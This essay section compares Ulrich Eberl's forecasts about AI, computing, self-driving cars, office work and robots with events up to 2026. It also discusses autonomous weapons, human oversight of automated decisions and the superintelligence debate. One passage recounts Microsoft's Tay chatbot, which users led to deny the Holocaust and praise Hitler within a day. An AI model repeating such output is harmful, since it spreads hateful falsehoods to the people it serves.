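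A well-known weakness of this reasoning is that one can multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss for almost any imaginable catastrophe, so the result is only as good as the evidence for the probability. But Mannino and colleagues proposed fairly modest measures. They asked for money for safety research, closer international cooperation and a check on the safety aspects of funded projects. They opposed a ban on risky AI research because they thought it would drive such research to countries with lower standards.

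Both sides had a stake in the debate. Wahlster ran an institute for AI research, and the discussion paper came from a foundation that listed itself among the organisations working on the problem. Still, Mannino and colleagues had the better argument on the point relevant to Eberl. He concluded that superintelligence was "probably" science fiction, which leaves some chance that it is not, and he never asks in his essay how small that chance would have to be before people could safely ignore it.

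### What Eberl wants done

Eberl's first demand is a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision in each case. He considers a ban the only solution, and cites the bans on biological weapons and on nuclear bombs in space as precedents. States gave up little when they agreed not to put nuclear weapons into orbit. The ban on biological weapons is a less encouraging precedent, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme. Autonomous weapons would be even harder to control, because the same drone can wait for a human command or attack without one, depending on its software.

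In 2018 Eberl wrote that international efforts had begun but needed to intensify. Talks had opened in Geneva in 2014 under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a ban. In 2023 the members asked a group of experts to work out elements of an agreement in time for a 2026 review conference, but left open whether the agreement would be binding.

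Eberl argues that people must make the essential decisions in civilian uses of AI. He gave hospitals, police operations and bank lending as examples in his interview with Erste Asset Management, which probably dates from late 2017, since he calls the film *Blade Runner 2049* new. His remark about lending is a little more credible because the fund company has ties to a banking group, so he is unlikely to have made it to please his host.

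The rule is sensible but incomplete. Mannino and colleagues describe a program that rates the creditworthiness of bank customers and disadvantages certain groups, although nobody programmed it to do so. A loan officer who sees one score at a time will not notice the bias and may approve every recommendation in good faith. In 2020 Eberl described a similar case, in which recruitment software at Amazon had marked women down because the company had mostly hired men. Someone has to compare many decisions to detect such a bias, even if a person signs off on each one.

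A person also needs grounds for disagreeing with the machine. Eberl praised IBM's Watson, a system that analyses texts, because it could show the sources behind a recommendation, which ordinary neural networks could not easily do. Wahlster went further and demanded that learning systems give explanations their users can understand. He imagined a program in a nuclear power station that recommends an emergency shutdown, and said the operator should not follow the advice if the explanation makes no sense to him. The example is strange, because an unnecessary shutdown is usually much less dangerous than a missed one. Mannino and colleagues add that statistical methods usually outperform human experts, including doctors. If so, a human veto in hospitals will sometimes lead to deaths, and Eberl's rule needs to specify who is responsible when a doctor overrules a correct diagnosis.

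Eberl saw risks to data protection in facial recognition, real-time surveillance and the automatic compilation of personal profiles from social media. He argued that companies and authorities should process data only for clearly defined purposes and in clearly separated areas, with more encryption and better checks on who has access. He also warned that every additional connection between systems gives hackers and saboteurs another way in, and he considered the security of smart machines one of the most important tasks of the future.

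The last item on his list is learning machines that behave reliably and ethically. He cites Tay as a warning, a chatbot that Microsoft released in the spring of 2016 to learn how people talk on the internet. Within 24 hours it was denying the Holocaust and praising Hitler, and the company had to take it offline. Eberl argues that Tay had learned from the wrong people, and that machines, like children, depend on the quality of their teachers. This somewhat understates Microsoft's responsibility, because the company had decided to let strangers shape the program's behaviour after its release and should have expected some of them to abuse this. Eberl hoped that the new field of machine ethics, which already had its first university chairs, would help to prevent such failures.

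## How his forecasts compare with events up to 2026

Most of Eberl's forecasts, including those on energy and cities, concern 2050, so nobody can check them yet. Five of his claims about computing and AI from 2017 and 2018 are easier to compare with events up to December 2026. The comparison is still rough, because five claims are too few to measure a forecaster's skill and only two of them give a year. Choosing the claims in hindsight also favours subjects on which a lot has happened since. In his 2018 essay, Eberl expressly called only one statement a prediction, that machines will never match people in emotional and social intelligence. It has no deadline, so events can never confirm it.

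### Computing power for the same price

In his essay for bpb, Eberl expected the chips of 2040 to calculate a thousand times faster than those of 2018, store a thousand times more data and transmit a thousand times more data per second, at the same price. That is about ten doublings in 22 years, or one every 2.2 years, which equals growth of roughly 37 per cent a year.

This forecast was more cautious than it sounds, because Eberl expected progress to slow down. He put the fall in the cost of computing since the mid-1990s at a factor of 10,000, which is about 13 doublings in a similar period. He knew that manufacturers would soon reach a physical limit in shrinking the structures on a chip. He expected them to keep improving chips by stacking these structures and using components that need far less energy.

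The right measure is how much computing a given sum buys. *Trends in GPU price-performance*, by Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022) for the research group Epoch AI, compares 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. The number of calculations per second that a dollar buys doubled about every 2.5 years across all of them, and about every 2.1 years for the processors that researchers commonly used in machine learning. Over 22 years, the slower trend would give a factor of about 450, less than half of what Eberl expected, and the faster one about 1,600. His forecast requires a factor of about 16 by the end of 2026, while the slower trend gives 11 or 12 and the faster one 19.

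He may well turn out to be roughly right about speed, at least for chips that run AI. Part of the recent gain in speed comes from calculating with shorter, less precise numbers, which works for neural networks but not for many other programs. His forecast for storage looks less accurate. Memory prices have fallen much more slowly since about 2010 than before, and they rose steeply in late 2025 because AI data centres were buying so much memory.

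Epoch AI (2026) also estimates, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes seven and a half years. This doesn't show that the forecast was far too low, because the forecast was about price and the total also grows when companies buy more chips.

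Eberl has changed his deadline for the thousandfold rise a little over time. It was 25 years in the jacket text of *Smarte Maschinen*, and he returned to that figure in 2020. The 25-year deadline requires one doubling every 2.5 years, which exactly matches the slower of the two trends, and is the safer forecast.

He also repeated his Siemens-era comparison of a 50-cent chip with a 500-euro notebook. This version of the forecast is easier to achieve than it looks, because much of the 500 euros pays for the screen, battery and case.

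### Cars on autopilot

Eberl wrote in the same essay that people would soon switch their vehicles to autopilot on motorways, and by about 2030 on country roads and in cities as well. He didn't say what he meant by autopilot. If he meant that the car steers and brakes while the driver keeps watching the road, such systems were already on sale when he wrote. The forecast is only interesting if he meant that the driver may read a newspaper until the car asks for help.

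German law has allowed this since 2017. Mercedes began selling such a system in Germany in 2022, but only for motorway traffic moving at up to 60 kilometres an hour, in practice traffic jams. BMW followed in 2024. At the end of that year, the licensing authority approved the Mercedes system for up to 95 kilometres an hour, but only in the right-hand lane and behind another vehicle. Mercedes left it out of the revised S-Class in early 2026 after weak demand. A very restricted version thus arrived four years after Eberl's forecast of "soon", and the motorway part of the forecast has come true only in a narrow sense.

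Driverless cars have advanced faster in cities than Eberl expected, but as taxis rather than private cars. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other American cities. It began taking ordinary passengers onto motorways only in November 2025, whereas Eberl had expected motorways to come before cities. Motorways have no pedestrians or crossings, but stopping on one can be deadly, while a car that can't handle a situation in a city can usually stop. A taxi company can also choose its streets, map them in detail and keep staff on call, whereas a private owner expects a car to cope wherever the owner is going.

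In an interview in the same issue, Raúl Rojas described something closer to what arrived first, which was shared self-driving taxis. He wanted 100,000 of them to replace Berlin's 1.3 million cars and take people to the underground or straight to their destination. Germany has permitted driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021, but its projects have moved more slowly than American ones. In 2025 Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA was still testing its self-driving minibuses in Hamburg with safety drivers on board.

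The 2030 deadline is still more than three years away. If taxi rides count, the forecast for cities had already come true in some places by 2020. But Eberl wrote about "our vehicles", and his forecast will probably be wrong for private cars on ordinary German country roads.

### Narrow specialists

In about 2017, Eberl described computers to Erste Asset Management as "blinkered specialists" and ruled out any general form of intelligence for the foreseeable future. If general intelligence means the ability to handle many different kinds of task, a single system that handles many of them without separate programming for each would prove him wrong.

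That happened within about five years. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could translate, summarise, explain a contract and write a computer program without a separate system for each task. Its successors often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Infobae (2026), in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*, took the 90% figure from a securities filing by Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude.

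These models are still much better at some things than at others, but so are people, and that does not make them "blinkered specialists". The term fits a chess program, which cannot advise anyone on a tenancy agreement. This was Eberl's clearest miss, and it matters more than an ordinary wrong guess because it was his reason for telling readers, "do not be afraid of a machine revolution!" The reassurance may still be sound, but it now needs another reason.

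Many people who knew the field made the same mistake. Rojas, who had worked in AI for 35 years, said in his interview that speech recognition was still not great and that robots would certainly not become cleverer than people in this century. Eberl was, if anything, more impressed than Rojas by what machines could already do.

Eberl wrote in 2018 that programs could paint like Rembrandt or compose like Bach, but that no machine had "so far" produced anything completely new. This was a claim about AI up to that point rather than a forecast, so later events cannot make it false. It was debatable even then, though. Near the beginning of the same essay, he mentioned software that had examined tissue samples and found signs of cancer previously unknown to doctors. Most people would have called this a discovery if a medical researcher had made it.

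Eberl left open how far creative machines would get, and a recent result in mathematics gives a fairly good answer. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A suitable square grid gives slightly more pairs than points, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026 and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The model could not have copied the answer from a book, because mathematicians had been looking for it for eighty years.

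*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis by djbinder (2026) on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. These figures give little support to the possible objection that a machine can find a counterexample by prolonged searching, without any new idea.

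Most human mathematicians only recombine known methods, so a standard of "completely new" that excludes the models' proofs for doing so would also exclude most of the work in mathematics journals.

### Common sense and perception

TUM put this forecast most plainly in its March 2018 profile, writing that common sense, along with emotional and social intelligence, would remain unique to humans "for a long time to come". In his essay, Eberl also repeated the old rule that what is hard for people is easy for computers, and vice versa. His examples were walking, catching a ball and avoiding obstacles, which are easy for a healthy person but hard for a robot.

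He was too pessimistic about computers' common sense in written language. His sentence about the officials and the demonstrators is a well-known type of test question in which a computer must work out whom a pronoun refers to. By 2019, a year after the essay, the best language models answered about 90 per cent of such questions correctly.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer, broader test of 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. Kelly and colleagues built the questions from ones that at least one model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, or about 11 to 22 wrong answers each. Their average fell to 86 per cent when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of a question.

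The fall is partly due to arithmetic. A model with a 97 per cent chance on each try would get five independent tries in a row right only 86 per cent of the time, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily show a separate weakness. It may still be the more useful figure, because a care robot, for example, would need to recognise a hot stove every time. The selection of questions makes the models look worse than a random sample of easy questions would, although people would presumably find either set easy.

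The models' errors support Eberl better than their scores do. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. A model that misreads a picture can reason correctly from there and still get the wrong answer. In 2018 Rojas described a fatal case of the same problem, in which a Tesla did not brake because its camera could not tell a white lorry across the road from the clouds behind it.

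Eberl's rule about easy and hard tasks also applies to handling objects. In 2020 he cited the robotics researcher Sami Haddadin's observation that moving the pieces in chess or Go is far harder for a machine than winning the game. Haddadin's team had needed years to work out how best to teach a robot arm to open locks with different keys. The arm first had to learn about its own body, such as how many joints it had and what happened when it applied a force to one of them.

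That year Eberl also wrote that even in 2040, artificial systems would probably be far behind the brain in energy use, flexibility, efficient learning and practical intelligence. He may well be right about energy use. Practical intelligence will be harder to judge, because a system can pass a common-sense exam and still be unable to clear a table. So far, he has been wrong about common sense in text and largely right about seeing and handling things, though he did not clearly separate the two.

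### Office work

Eberl expected machines to take over routine office tasks, especially finding and processing information. He expected this to affect accountants, tax advisers, logistics staff and financial analysts, and he thought automation would also affect cleaners, warehouse workers and drivers. He expected little change for researchers, designers, artists, nurses, teachers and managers. He thought many jobs would change but not necessarily disappear, and that new ones would appear, as they had in software, which had almost no developers in the early 1980s and more than 20 million by 2018.

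A lasting fall in office employment, with the people affected unable to find other work, would be evidence against his forecast. American figures, the easiest to find, show nothing so clear. *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, 2026) put unemployment at a low 4.0 per cent in November 2026, but hiring had stalled. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026) reported Goldman Sachs's count of 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people whom US employers typically lay off or dismiss each month.

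The count could be too high or too low. A company may blame AI for cuts it wanted to make anyway, because this sounds better to investors than falling sales. Another may quietly stop hiring junior staff and never appear in the count. AI also creates work, and Goldman estimates that construction employment connected with data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. But a dismissed customer-service agent will not necessarily become an electrician, so the new jobs may not help the people who lost theirs.

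Eberl's list of occupations has proved less accurate than his general idea. He expected designers to be largely unaffected, but Goldman sees AI hurting employment in graphic design, as well as in marketing, customer service and parts of the technology industry. Software development, his example of new work, is now one of the occupations in which AI does the most. He also listed researchers as safe, but the mathematical results make that look doubtful, at least for the content of their work.

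Programmers at Anthropic fit his general idea better, since they increasingly direct and review the model's work instead of writing code line by line. Eberl had predicted that people would plan, decide and guarantee quality while machines did the simpler parts. It is still unclear how many people a company needs for this, and his forecast gave no number. As worded, his forecast that "most jobs will change" is almost certain to come true, but the employment figures so far don't show whether the jobs will also survive.

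### From chatbots to cognitive robots

Since ChatGPT arrived, Eberl has returned to the subject of robots. *Der neue Boom*, an undated announcement on the events site Rausgegangen, advertised a talk he gave in Munich on "cognitive robots". According to the announcement, AI was getting a body, ChatGPT and similar programs were "just the beginning", and the next boom would come from "large behavioral models".

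These models predict movement roughly as language models predict text. A person guides a robot through a task many times, usually by remote control, while a computer records the camera pictures and the robot's movements. A network then learns to predict the next stretch of movement from the camera pictures and the person's request. If the training covers enough different tasks, the robot may need only a few demonstrations to learn another one. These recordings are much scarcer than text because somebody has to produce each one with a real robot or a good simulation.

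According to the announcement, the new robots could grasp objects, break a spoken command down into actions and recognise people's gestures and facial expressions. They would also behave without endangering anyone, which is a bold claim. In 2018 Eberl had described factory robots that stop within a fraction of a second if their sensors detect that they might injure someone. This works for an arm bolted to a bench, but a two-legged robot that suddenly switches off its motors can fall on someone nearby. However, the organiser wrote the announcement, which also says that Eberl would explain the remaining hurdles.

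He has also written about the subject in a three-part magazine cover story. One part, on care, describes an international centre under construction in Garmisch-Partenkirchen. Robots there are meant to help people live at home for longer and to ease the burden on nursing staff. He also reports studies in which contact with smart robots benefited the mental abilities of people with dementia. Another part follows robot competitions, where a German team has been among the best for more than ten years. *Smarte Maschinen* had also opened with a robot competition.

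In 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released, Eberl asked whether an AI system needs a robot body, with sight, hearing and touch, to form its own model of the world. Language models have since learned a great deal without one, which suggests that a body isn't necessary for learning much of what people know. It may still be necessary for learning physical tasks such as grasping a glass or helping someone out of bed.

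Success with such robots would also weaken part of his case against superintelligence. He had argued that machines could acquire everyday knowledge only by watching people for a long time, and a robot in a care home would do that. The obstacle to machines understanding daily life would then be smaller than he assumed in 2018, though his point about biological bodies would be unaffected.

Eberl does not appear to have drawn this conclusion in public. There is no known statement from 2023 to 2026 in which he revises his view of general intelligence or superintelligence, and the announcement of his talk mentions neither. His enthusiasm for cognitive robots doesn't show that he has changed his mind, because he was already enthusiastic about robots when he thought superintelligence belonged to science fiction. His last known judgement on superintelligent machines was that they were nowhere in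 sight. He made it in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT.
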